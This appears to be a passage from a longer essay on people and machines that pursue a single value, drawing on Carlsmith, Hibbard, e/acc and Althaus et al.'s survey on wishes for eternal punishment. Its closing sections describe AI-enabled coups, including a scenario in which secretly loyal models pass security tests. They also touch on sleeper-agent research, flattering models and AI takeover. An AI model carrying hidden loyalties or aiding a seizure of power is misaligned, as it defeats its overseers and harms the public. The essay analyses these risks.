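A curious machine might also need only a small fraction of us. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share of humanity that holds some opinion to within about one percentage point, and a sample of a million reduces the error to about a tenth of a point. A machine seeking the general laws of human behavior would learn very little more from the remaining eight billion people.

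Musk could answer that every person is individually interesting, so losing anyone would mean losing something to know. But curiosity about particular facts could also lead to disaster. Alexander imagines a machine that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because it would then know everything about the empty space that was left. During training, the same machine might have delighted its makers by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune.

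Alexander thinks that nobody could give a machine exactly the kind of curiosity they intended anyway. He reasons that training rewards behavior, and many different goals produce the same behavior while the machine is weak. He was also unconvinced by Musk's worry that goals could flip into their opposites. In 2023 he had seen little evidence of this, and he argued that a machine trained to be curious could flip too and come to prefer boring moon dust to people.

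He recommended an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. A machine whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Musk's complaint about whose morality to use does not support his own plan, because he would still be choosing the machine's goal for everyone and could not undo the choice.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths. Over a century, a machine could probably discover more with the electricity a city uses for heating than the city's people could.

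xAI's best-known product, the chatbot Grok, answers its users' questions and does tasks for them, much as its competitors do. A chatbot that pursued only its own curiosity would not sell well.

### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), explained its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose AI hardware company, Extropic, has received $14.1 million in funding, according to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

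The founders base their argument on thermodynamics. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, and entropy roughly measures how much energy has become useless. Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, they claim that the universe strongly favors arrangements of matter that capture free energy and turn it into entropy. In their view, life does this, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy directs resources toward the companies that do it best. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations.

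If the goal were really to maximize entropy, supporting intelligence would be an inefficient way to pursue it. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has more than a billion billion times as much entropy as the Sun does now, so a literal maximizer would push every star into a black hole and leave nobody alive. The founders would surely reject this, because they want energy to support civilization and intelligence. But that means their goal doesn't come from physics. One reader of their text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because, the doctor says, the universe wants to recycle the nutrients in her body. You would look for another doctor even if this one were right about the nutrients.

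A world that maximized intelligence might not contain any humans. The founders have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and expect consciousness to move into machines in order to reach the stars. They compare people who insist on the human form to those who once insisted that the Earth was the center of the universe. They doubt that unconscious machines would replace us, because they think such "zombies" would lose out in evolution to conscious minds. This is a guess, and bacteria are a possible counterexample, since they have thrived for billions of years and probably feel nothing.

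Their case against central control is much stronger. They argue that planners use models too simple for a complex society, that information becomes less accurate as it rises through a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below. The projection that assumed Chinese fertility would stay at three children per woman for a century is a good example of the first problem, and the imaginary harvests reported by Cambodian officials are a good example of the second.

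They also cite Fisher's theorem, a result from evolutionary theory, which says that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members differ more. Suppose half the companies in an economy grow by 20 percent a year and the other half do not grow. Average growth is 10 percent in the first year. The growing companies then make up 54.5 percent of the economy, so average growth rises to 10.9 percent in the second year and keeps rising toward 20 percent. If a regulator had made every company grow by exactly 10 percent a year, the average would have stayed at 10 percent.

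The same reasoning counts against giving a single goal to a single superintelligence, which would be the most powerful central planner in history. The founders also like the idea of many small states with different governments competing for members. In this respect they are less like Pol Pot than their talk of the universe's will might suggest.

But competition selects for growth, so the successful half in the example would have taken over just as surely if it had grown by poisoning rivers or deceiving its customers. People limit such behavior with laws and boycotts, some of which the founders would count as harmful suppression of variety. Variety also protects us only when failures stay local. A bad company can go bankrupt without bankrupting the others, but if it released a superintelligence, the others might not have time to learn from the mistake.

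### Real commitments and slogans

Someone truly committed to maximizing one thing would accept whatever that required, including losing everything else they cared about. Hibbard came close to giving a machine such a commitment. He described how to build its values and wanted the law to require them. But he withdrew the plan when he saw that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Someone who valued only satisfaction would have no reason to call this an error. Hibbard also cared about people remaining themselves, although his stated goal did not mention it.

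Of the four, only Schmidhuber has an exact formula and working programs. He used them to make agents better at other tasks, so compression progress was mainly a tool for him, though he may have claimed more for it in talks.

Musk used "maximally curious" as a slogan when he proposed it as a goal for a machine. He recommended curiosity because he expected it to keep humans alive, which suggests that he valued human survival rather than curiosity for its own sake. In the same 2023 discussion, he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could. Someone who wanted as much knowledge as possible, whatever happened to people, would have wanted to speed it up.

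The effective accelerationists are harder to classify. They never define the "utility" that civilization is supposed to extract from energy, so an engineer could not program a machine with their goal. But they say that human bodies matter less than the growth of intelligence, and they accept a future in which machines replace us. Unlike Musk and Hibbard, they have therefore given up something most people care about for the sake of their principle.

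A slogan does little harm while its author can look at the results and object. It becomes dangerous if someone builds it into a machine that acts before the author has thought of everything the slogan left out. Nobody had built the machine Hibbard proposed in 2001, so he had time to find his error, which he acknowledged in 2012.

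## Whether a person with one explicit value is as dangerous as an artificial maximizer

Hibbard withdrew his plan because he cared about more than his stated goal, but someone who had really given up all values except one would not have that reason to stop. Before judging how dangerous such a person would be, it helps to ask how dangerous anyone would be with unlimited power.

### The argument that we are paperclip maximizers to each other

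In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith takes the fragility argument, which Yudkowsky made about machines, and applies it to people. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will eventually gain the power to rearrange the reachable universe, and will push it as far as possible toward their own goal.
2. Pushing that far toward a goal even slightly different from yours leaves almost nothing you value.
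3. Other people's goals differ from yours at least slightly, even after everyone has reflected.
4. So if another person gains this power, almost nothing you value will be left.
5. To you, that person is therefore a paperclip maximizer.

Carlsmith imagines that classical utilitarians might, after reflection, split over whether the best possible pleasure is hedonium-1 or hedonium-2. The two groups would agree about nearly everything else in ethics, but each would see a universe full of the other's hedonium as a waste of matter.

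Such splits are hard to foresee from ordinary life. Alexander thinks moral systems agree in everyday cases because people built them all to fit those cases. He suggests that at the extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality would have us sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and a morality of strict rules would make us all libertarians. Carlsmith adds that classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs, yet the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' is empty.

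The argument also applies to your future self. Reading a book or falling in love may change your values a little, so by step 2 you couldn't trust the person you become. Only you, as you are now, would be fit to rule. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks "tons of humans" would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. If he is right, at least one of the steps must fail for many people.

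### How different the values have to be

Step 2 is false if "slightly different" means close in every possible case. Suppose you and a neighbor each score all possible worlds from 0 to 100, and your scores for the same world never differ by more than 3 points. If you give your favorite world 100, she gives it at least 97. She scores her own favorite at least as high, so you give that one at least 94. If she ruled the universe and brought about her favorite world, you would lose at most 6 points.

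A neighbor is dangerous if they agree with you about every world either of you has seen but differ by 90 points about worlds nobody has seen. The hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 groups could differ in this way, because each has a precise opinion about an extreme case. Most people have never adopted a moral system and may have no settled opinion about such cases, so it is hard to say how far apart they are.

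*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* gives a stricter definition of failure. A goal is partially catastrophic for human value if, as the optimizer gets more powerful, expected human value eventually falls below a given level and stays there. This must happen for every optimizer and every set of starting beliefs. Carlsmith does not try to prove anything that strong about two people.

Someone can also be a paperclip maximizer to you without your being one to them. A negative utilitarian would be content with a universe of paperclips, since paperclips do not suffer, and nearly as content with a universe of perfect bliss. But a classical utilitarian would hate the negative utilitarian's empty universe.

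One reader of the essay objected that its argument would also make ordinary population growth bad for you, because new people who don't share your values reduce your share of power. Yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, since strangers grow our food and invent our medicines. The reader is right about ordinary life, but none of those 8 billion people can rearrange the universe, and their usefulness to us now is little evidence of what they would do if they could.

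### Would reflection bring people together?

Step 3 would fail if everyone's values converged after enough learning and thought. People might converge because they all have similar bodies, genes and brains, which no machine shares. Carlsmith calls the hope that this similarity is enough a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Yudkowsky himself has given a reason to doubt it. Experience can correct a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but it need not correct an unusual goal, which doesn't. Many different goals are consistent, and a mind could settle on any of them even after thinking for a very long time. Yudkowsky was explaining why machines might end up with bad goals, but Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why the argument should apply only to machines.

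Reflection can still help if someone's single value depends on a factual mistake. A man who wants only to destroy a group of plotters would have no reason to continue if he learned that there was no plot. But "only pleasure is good" makes no prediction that could turn out false. A hedonist might change her mind after thinking about the experience machine, but she might also remain a hedonist however long she reflected.

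Some researchers want machines to act on their principals' idealized reflection, which is what those principals would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that such reflection might not deradicalize a fanatic. If he believes his holy book is perfect, he sees nothing in it that further learning could improve. The person he wishes to be may be more devout and less willing to compromise, so making him more like that person would make him worse.

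In the paper's thought experiment, the ruler of a theocratic state obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI that cared only about what he wanted might spare him this pain and change the world to fit his beliefs. According to the paper, fanatics often try to change reality in this way. One example it gives is Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted to make predictions in the Torah come true.

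In 2004, Yudkowsky was more hopeful about a similar case. He suggested that building an aligned superintelligence would take so much intellectual humility that terrorists able to do it would probably see why they should not simply give it a list of commandments. Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatics could steal the technology or adapt someone else's, much as the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming more open-minded about communism.

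Much depends on who designs the reflection. A machine could teach the ruler all the relevant facts, even against his will, before asking what he wants. The paper suggests that some fanatics might even agree to this if told that more knowledge could only prove them right. But if the ruler controls the machine, he can refuse. Nobody has put a real fanatic through such a process, so the evidence comes from how fanatics react to ordinary contradictions. Even so, according to the paper, many fanatics could eventually reform.

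People who are not fanatics also put their beliefs ahead of evidence. The same paper reports that about 30 percent of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He said we should not assume that a head of state with very bad values would become nice after becoming rich, powerful or a mind running on a computer. He added that some people would want an AI to help them promote their religion, "not to help me question it".

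### Wanting only so much

Step 1 assumes that the person in charge never has enough. According to Althaus and colleagues, most people are satisficers who compromise and do what is convenient, while fanatics are more likely to maximize and would ultimately want every atom in the universe to follow their ideology. They suggest that most people pursuing their own comfort would be satisfied with a galaxy or two.

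The claim about fanatics rests on examples, such as Hitler's thousand-year Reich and ISIS's plans for a global caliphate, rather than on measurement. Some fanatics want something quite small. ISIS wasted fighters and money on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. A person who wants one holy place may refuse every compromise over it but have no use for other galaxies. Such a person is uncompromising without being insatiable, and a would-be ruler of the universe must be insatiable to fit Carlsmith's argument.

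Wants that can be satisfied may also fail to restrain a person who has an ideology. Suppose a woman values both her own comfort and an ideology. Spending g galaxies on comfort is worth 100g / (g + 1), which can never exceed 100, while each galaxy spent on the ideology adds 1. The value of comfort rises at a rate of 100 / (g + 1)² per galaxy, which falls to 1 when g is 9, so she will spend her first nine galaxies on comfort and the rest on the ideology.

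| Galaxies she controls | Spent on comfort | Spent on the ideology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 |
| 20 billion | 9 | 19,999,999,991 |

Anyone who knew her when she had a single galaxy would have said she cared only about comfort. Her ideology had no effect on how she spent her resources until she had more than comfort could use. Great power can make someone behave almost like a single-minded maximizer without any change in her values. If the second value is kindness to strangers, this is good news, and Carlsmith describes the hope that people will satisfy their selfish wants and then act mainly on more generous ones. He calls this another convenient hypothesis. He also asks why we could not give an AI wants that can be satisfied in the same way, if having them would make people safe.

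A person who has renounced all values but one has no desire for comfort to satisfy first, so whether they ever stop depends only on whether the remaining value can be fully satisfied. China's planners would have stopped when the population reached 700 million, but a hedonist would always seek more pleasure. A goal that can be completed can still be dangerous, since a negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimize suffering, would stop only after everyone was dead if they had enough power.

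### Buying safety through trade

Moral trade could protect people even from someone who cares nothing for them. Althaus and colleagues take an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. The two groups could divide the universe equally or fill all of it with people who are both blissful and wise. If these people achieve 90 percent of the possible bliss and 90 percent of the possible wisdom, each group gets 90 percent of what it wants, compared with 50 percent from an equal division.

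A person with one value can be an excellent trading partner. A pure hedonist, for example, has no pride or sacred ground to defend, so she will accept any deal that produces more pleasure. A Nazi is much harder to trade with because he wants the other side not to exist, and no shared society could satisfy both. Many fanatics also see compromise itself as betrayal. Their threats are easy to believe, but people who know a fanatic considers them evil have good reason to doubt his promises.

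*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* applies this to the suffering of digital minds. Suppose that the cheapest way to train an AI causes it to suffer. A selfish company might use a slightly less efficient method if altruists paid it to. Someone who wanted the suffering for its own sake would be far harder to pay off, because the altruists would be asking him to give up what he wanted.

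Even the hedonist trades only because the others can refuse her. Suppose she could try to seize the whole universe, with a probability p of getting everything and otherwise nothing. On average, trying gives her p × 100 percent of the possible pleasure, and the deal gives her 90 percent, so she will attack only if p is above 0.9. A person with other values might refuse to attack at any odds, but someone who has renounced those values would consider only the odds. Carlsmith attributes the same worry about machines to Yudkowsky, who expects them to become so powerful that humans will have nothing to offer in return for their lives. Carlsmith therefore thinks the danger depends partly on the balance of power.

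### People who like paperclips

Most of us would not kill our neighbors even if we could get away with it and had a better use for their land. In his next essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that this restraint is part of human values, and that the fragility argument tends to leave it out. He calls it niceness, meaning that we treat other people's wishes as reasons even when we do not share them.

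Carlsmith asks us to imagine humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat people kindly and stack boxes of paperclips in their garages. Their values are very different from ours, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. Suppose they grow rich by honest means and gain control of most of the universe's resources, while everyone else keeps a safe and very generous amount of space. He thinks filling the rest with paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he considers it a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they own, more like one country beating another to empty land.

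The thought experiment separates two dangers that people often treat as one. A ruler might kill us, or might leave us alive and waste the rest of the universe. Very little niceness is enough to prevent the first. Sparing the Milky Way would mean giving up about one twenty-billionth of the reachable galaxies. So if a hedonist cared about the lives of everyone now living even one ten-billionth as much as she cared about filling the universe with pleasure, she would leave them their galaxy. She would still fill the other galaxies with pleasure, even if other people had plans for them.

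A strict single-value maximizer has no concern for other people's rights, so a classical utilitarian with enough power would in theory replace us all. Carlsmith adds that this would be true whether she wanted bliss or something more varied and fun, as long as her preferred pattern was all that counted. The people in his example who like paperclips are harmless only because they also value other people's rights. He stipulates that they will keep respecting those rights after they become dominant, which we could not assume about someone who valued only paperclips.

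Real people who claim a single value often seem to keep this second value too. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer built by very slow aliens, whose society did things Fridman considered terrible. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman would not slaughter all the aliens while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed. Neither man is a strict utilitarian, so the conversation doesn't show what a strict utilitarian would do. The supporters of a hedonium shockwave offered to spare inhabited solar systems, but they did so partly to calm their opponents, and they could withdraw the offer once those opponents were powerless.

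Respect for boundaries also has limits that people must argue about. Carlsmith would not let anyone torture children or digital minds in their own home. Some people may sincerely see a neighbor's religion or way of life as a similar evil. A fanatic who accepts that boundaries matter but sees violations everywhere could interfere with almost everyone and still consider himself tolerant.

### Can anyone really have only one value?

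Another reply is that a person's values are not something anyone could maximize. Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of badly connected parts without a clear goal. He thinks what they eventually want will depend on accidental details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this describes people well too. He warns against judging other people by imagining each as a superintelligent ruler who has turned all their motives into one consistent goal.

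If a woman wants to be a good mother, a good scientist and a good friend, there may be no fact about which arrangement of all the galaxies would suit her best. If she had great power, she might look for projects that fit all her concerns, and leave things alone when those concerns conflicted. Fragility would then be less of a worry in her case, because it concerns the outcomes at the top of a ranking, and she has no complete ranking. But she might also ask an AI to help her become more consistent, and Carlsmith's argument would apply to the values that resulted.

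The reply works least well for someone with one explicit value, because the point of adopting a single principle is to be able to rank all possible outcomes. Such a person has deliberately become more like a machine in this respect. A hedonist, for example, can in theory rank any two universes by comparing their totals of pleasure.

Few people live entirely by a single value, as Hibbard found. If a man says that only money matters but also loves his daughter, an AI that obeyed his stated principle would turn her into money. An AI that worked out what he would want after seeing the result would leave her alone. This kind of idealized reflection may fail with a sincere fanatic, but it could protect everyone from a person who has misunderstood his own values.

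None of this helps if the renunciation is real. Reflection will not help someone who truly has no other values, because there are none for it to bring out. They will trade only while trading serves their goal, and they will have no regard for boundaries. If that goal is also unlimited, they would be as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer with the same abilities and power. Being human would matter only because humans are much less likely to be like this.

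### Goals that are worse than indifference

A person could also be worse than a paperclip maximizer, because the maximizer would leave nobody alive to suffer. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that an AI with slightly wrong human values might cause far more suffering than one with completely alien values. An AI that almost shared our values would care about minds and keep many of them in existence, so a mistake about how to treat them could be terrible.

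Tomasik's argument implies that partial success in giving a machine good values could be worse than failure. The table compares three attempts, using made-up probabilities. A machine with exactly the right values is worth 100, a paperclip maximizer is worth 0, and a near miss that fills the future with misery is worth −100.

| Attempt | Right values | Paperclips | Terrible near miss | Expected value |
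|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0 |
| Careful | 20% | 40% | 40% | −20 |
| Excellent | 90% | 5% | 5% | 85 |

The careful attempt is twenty times as likely to succeed as the crude one, but it is worse on average. This result depends on near misses becoming much more common as people get closer to the target. If the careful attempt had a 10 percent chance of a terrible near miss instead of 40 percent, and the other 30 percentage points were added to the chance of paperclips, its expected value would be 10. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the argument shows only that a more careful attempt could be worse on average.

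Every human ruler starts close to good values in one sense, because even a cruel person knows what minds are and what hurts them. But a cruel person may want other people to stay alive so that they can suffer. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes two sources of this wish. Sadists enjoy other people's pain, although some regret this and would change if they could. Fanatics may think that their enemies deserve pain. Both give other people's welfare negative weight, while a paperclip maximizer gives it zero weight.

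Althaus and colleagues therefore fear that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control an intent-aligned AI, rather than from an AI that escapes control. Even if the fanatics held only 1 percent of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, they would have 200 million in which to punish people.

Fanatics also far outnumber the philosophers whose views usually appear in such thought experiments. The paper estimates that the world has fewer than 1,000 radical negative utilitarians but between 500 million and 1 billion ideological fanatics. The second estimate relies mainly on surveys about support for violence, and the paper stresses that it depends heavily on where one draws the line. Most of the people it counts surely have many other values and would never want to rearrange a galaxy to serve a single one.

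### How many people want eternal punishment?

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common the wish for extreme punishment is. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with three statements: that if hell did not exist, we should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever"; that they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that the world should have such a system.

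To count, respondents had to agree with a statement, choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. The researchers called those who met all three conditions "consistent and concerning".

| Statement | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
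| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

These percentages describe only 1,084 people, about 35 percent of those surveyed. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, did not say they had answered honestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded people whose answers did not add up, such as anyone who said that 80 percent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 percent deserved unbearable pain forever, because the total of 140 percent exceeded the limit of 110.

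The exclusions were heaviest in Pakistan, where 13 percent of the sample remained. Of the remaining respondents, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. A person who really wanted eternal punishment for many people should have had no trouble answering consistently, so much of the agreement was probably careless. The results were similar in an even stricter sample of 748 people from all six countries, though respondents were somewhat less punitive.

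The countries are also hard to compare because the researchers recruited people through paid online panels, which do not represent whole populations. In the United States, 39 percent of the people from one panel were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent from another. Some words may also have meant slightly different things in translation.

Respondents who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on questions related to fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations fit the authors' theory but are modest. Even at 0.37, one ranking accounts for only about 14 percent (0.37²) of the variation in the other. The survey also did not look for people with a single value, and someone who wants hell for murderers may care about many other things, including mercy for everyone else.

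Religious belief could either encourage or prevent an attempt to build a hell. Christian and Muslim scriptures describe hell in detail, but both religions hold that judgment belongs to God, so most believers would consider building one blasphemy. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed it. They worry more about confused or cruel people who use scripture as an excuse, and about secular fanatics who want to punish traitors. China's high percentages suggest that the wish does not require religion, since most people there are atheists or agnostics.

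The greatest weakness of the survey is that agreeing with a strange hypothetical has no consequences. Its authors suspect that many people read quickly and were simply expressing how much they disliked evil. Park's "Yes" to the question about destroying a tribe had the same weakness, because nobody could give him a button that would do it. But the authors also note that a powerful AI might one day ask its owner what he wants and then do it, so that giving the order would take no more effort than answering a survey.

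## What stopped past human maximizers, and what AI would change

Respondents to the survey about hell imagined a power that nobody has ever had. The means available to the people in the six cases ranged from a whole state to a car bomb to nothing at all. The table compares what they wanted with what got in their way.

| Case | Explicit value | What it left out | Power behind it | What limited or ended it |
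|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forestry | A large and steady timber harvest | Soil life and villagers' uses of the woods | State forest offices and private owners | Poor later growth, disease, other uses for the land |
| China's birth limits | About 700 million people by 2080 | Consent, the balance of ages and sexes | An authoritarian state and its local officials | Rural resistance, then too few births |
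| The Khmer Rouge | A pure, equal and self-sufficient peasant society | People's lives and freedom | A party and army that controlled the country | Invasion by Vietnam |
| Ending all suffering | No suffering | Consent and everything good in life | One bomber and, allegedly, a supplier | Lack of means, the bomber's death |
| Filling the universe with pleasure | As much pleasure as possible | Real relationships, discovery, variety | None so far | No technology |
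| One goal for a superintelligence | Satisfaction, discovery, curiosity or intelligence | People remaining themselves, or existing at all | Researchers and company founders | No such machine yet, Hibbard's second thoughts |

Only the first three had government backing, and each time the correction came late. The damage from planting only spruce took about a century to appear, and China kept its one-child limit for about 25 years after fertility had dropped below replacement level. Vietnam removed the Khmer Rouge in under four years, but by then almost two million people had died. An intent-aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what its principal wants, would affect each of these checks differently.

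### Helpers who can refuse

Pol Pot and China's leaders depended on huge numbers of people to carry out their orders, from searching Cambodian houses for rice to recording Chinese women's menstrual cycles. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats this dependence as a natural limit on power, because even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI that could do all of their jobs would remove that limit.

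Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, each of whom is 95 percent likely to cooperate. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If obedient robots replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch one another and often join the side they expect to win. In an established democracy this usually works against the plotters, because soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the law.

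Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, so it worries less about blind obedience to leaders than about bad compromises between the two. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival country is threatening war. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. A successful plotter could then replace even the allies who had helped him win, so he would no longer have to keep an inner circle satisfied.

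A second danger is a secret loyalty, which works like a spy inside an institution. Forethought describes how one could spread:

1. The head of an AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it.
4. The army buys systems from this line, and they pass its security tests.
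5. He orders them to seize power.

In April 2025, Forethought believed it would still be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a well-known model without anyone noticing. Researchers had built "sleeper agents" that hid their goals, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and training the models to do it took a lot of technical work. If AI did that work, there might be no human colleagues left to notice. Outside auditors might also miss the loyalty if their own AI was weaker than the company's.

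Someone could also gain exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. If each copy worked five times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes that AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, which may not happen by then. But someone plotting a coup would need far less labor than that, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. He might use the AI to design new weapons in secret or to hack the robots an army already had.

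With such a system, a plotter or a lone attacker like the Palm Springs bomber might not need a government.

### Accurate information

In Cambodia, where officials exaggerated their harvests, AI could have estimated each district's crop from satellite images and warned that a fixed quota would leave nothing to eat. It could also have told Chinese officials that families were already having fewer than three children and the number was still falling.

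The same information would help a ruler whose goal was harmful in itself. Under the one-child policy, Chinese parents could raise a second child if they hid it from the state. A system accurate enough to correct an exaggerated harvest report could also find a family's hidden bag of rice.

Fanatics have often harmed their own cause by ignoring facts. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, which failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". By attacking Pearl Harbor, Japan united a previously isolationist America against itself. But some fanatical regimes avoided some of this harm by letting engineers think freely about weapons, as the Soviet Union did with its nuclear bomb.

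AI might extend that exception to every subject. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a fanatic's AI could repeat his ideology to him while privately reasoning from evidence. He could then keep believing that his party never makes mistakes while the AI helped him make fewer. If he instead insisted that the AI share his beliefs, it might lose to rival systems built to find the truth. The outcome would depend partly on whether he cared more about winning or about being told he was right.

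### Resistance and escape

Chinese farmers won an exception to the one-child rule within four years, and German villagers kept taking firewood from forests that officials could not fully police. Political scientists have found that nonviolent protest often succeeds in changing governments. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that domestic protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes.

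AI would make protest harder. A government could use cameras and software to watch everyone at once, which no secret police has had enough staff to do. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of power without a coup. As AI replaces human work and thought, it can weaken direct controls such as voting and consumer choice, as well as the indirect control people have because institutions need them. For example, a government has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated if its revenue comes from the output of machines instead of citizens' taxes.

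People have also limited bad governments by leaving. Nazi Germany drove out many Jewish scientists, and some of them helped its enemies develop weapons to defeat it. If AI did a ruler's research, the ruler would lose much less when scientists fled. The ruler could also close the border with little harm to the economy, whereas closing the border has badly hurt North Korea's economy.

Opponents could use AI too, if they had models of similar quality. According to *Extreme power concentration*, AI models are already more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers. A dissident could use such a model to win supporters, but a government that controlled both the best model and the main websites would reach many more people. The same essay observes that economic, military and ideological power all tend to turn into political power, so an advantage in one area may spread.

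### Rivals, leaders' deaths and permanent regimes

Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge from power, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that AI could make foreign armies and leaders' deaths less likely to end a fanatical regime, which might then last forever.

Outsiders already have reasons to leave such regimes alone. North Korea's economy is tiny, at about $30 billion a year, but its weapons make attacking it very dangerous. Democracies often respect the sovereignty of countries whose governments commit terrible crimes, and they sometimes need a fanatic's help, as the Allies needed Stalin's against Hitler. If AI or settlement in space made defense much easier than attack, a weak regime could survive beside far stronger neighbors.

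Powerful rivals might still prevent anyone from taking over the whole world. In a forecast that Althaus and colleagues cite, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance that several actors, rather than one, would hold power after transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more worried. In an interview with ECPS, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he warns that the United States might eventually have almost sole control of the most powerful systems. A coup there would be especially dangerous because other countries might be too weak to reverse it.

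Death has stopped rulers more reliably than invasion has, but medicine might extend a ruler's life, or engineers might copy his mind into a computer. Neither would be necessary if an AI kept carrying out his instructions after he died. Successors have often changed a dead leader's policies, but an AI built to preserve those policies would have no ambition to change them.

A regime would have a real chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of ending kept falling. Suppose death, revolt and invasion together give it a 3 percent chance of ending each year. It then has an even chance of surviving 23 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent and it stayed there, the regime would have an even chance of surviving almost 700 years, but it would still end eventually. If the risk instead started at 3 percent and halved every year, the regime would have about a 94 percent chance of never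 ending.

Nobody knows whether AI could reduce the risk that far. Machines also fail, and an AI that had to interpret a dead man's orders in a changing world might drift from what he meant. But even a regime that lasted 700 years would have time to do enormous harm.

### Second thoughts

Hibbard changed his mind after years of thinking about his proposal. An honest AI could have shown him the flaw sooner. It could also tell a ruler what his staff were too frightened to say, because it would have no life or career to protect, unlike Hu Nim, the Cambodian minister who reportedly suggested bringing back money.

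Companies have some control over whether their models give such advice. Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and to tell people things they may not want to hear. Other models have flattered their users, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that this has led some users into delusions. A ruler might well choose a flattering adviser over an honest one.

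An AI could also act too quickly for its owner to reconsider. Critics of China's birth limits had decades to collect evidence against them, but an AI might carry out an order in an afternoon. The owner could tell it to pause before any irreversible step, but someone certain of his goal would see little point in waiting.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

One response to the danger of obedient AI is to build systems with good values of their own, which could refuse a dictator's orders. But if their makers got those values wrong, the systems might seize power themselves. Davidson (2025) compares the two kinds of takeover in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leans toward thinking a takeover by a person would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note and is not confident in the conclusion.

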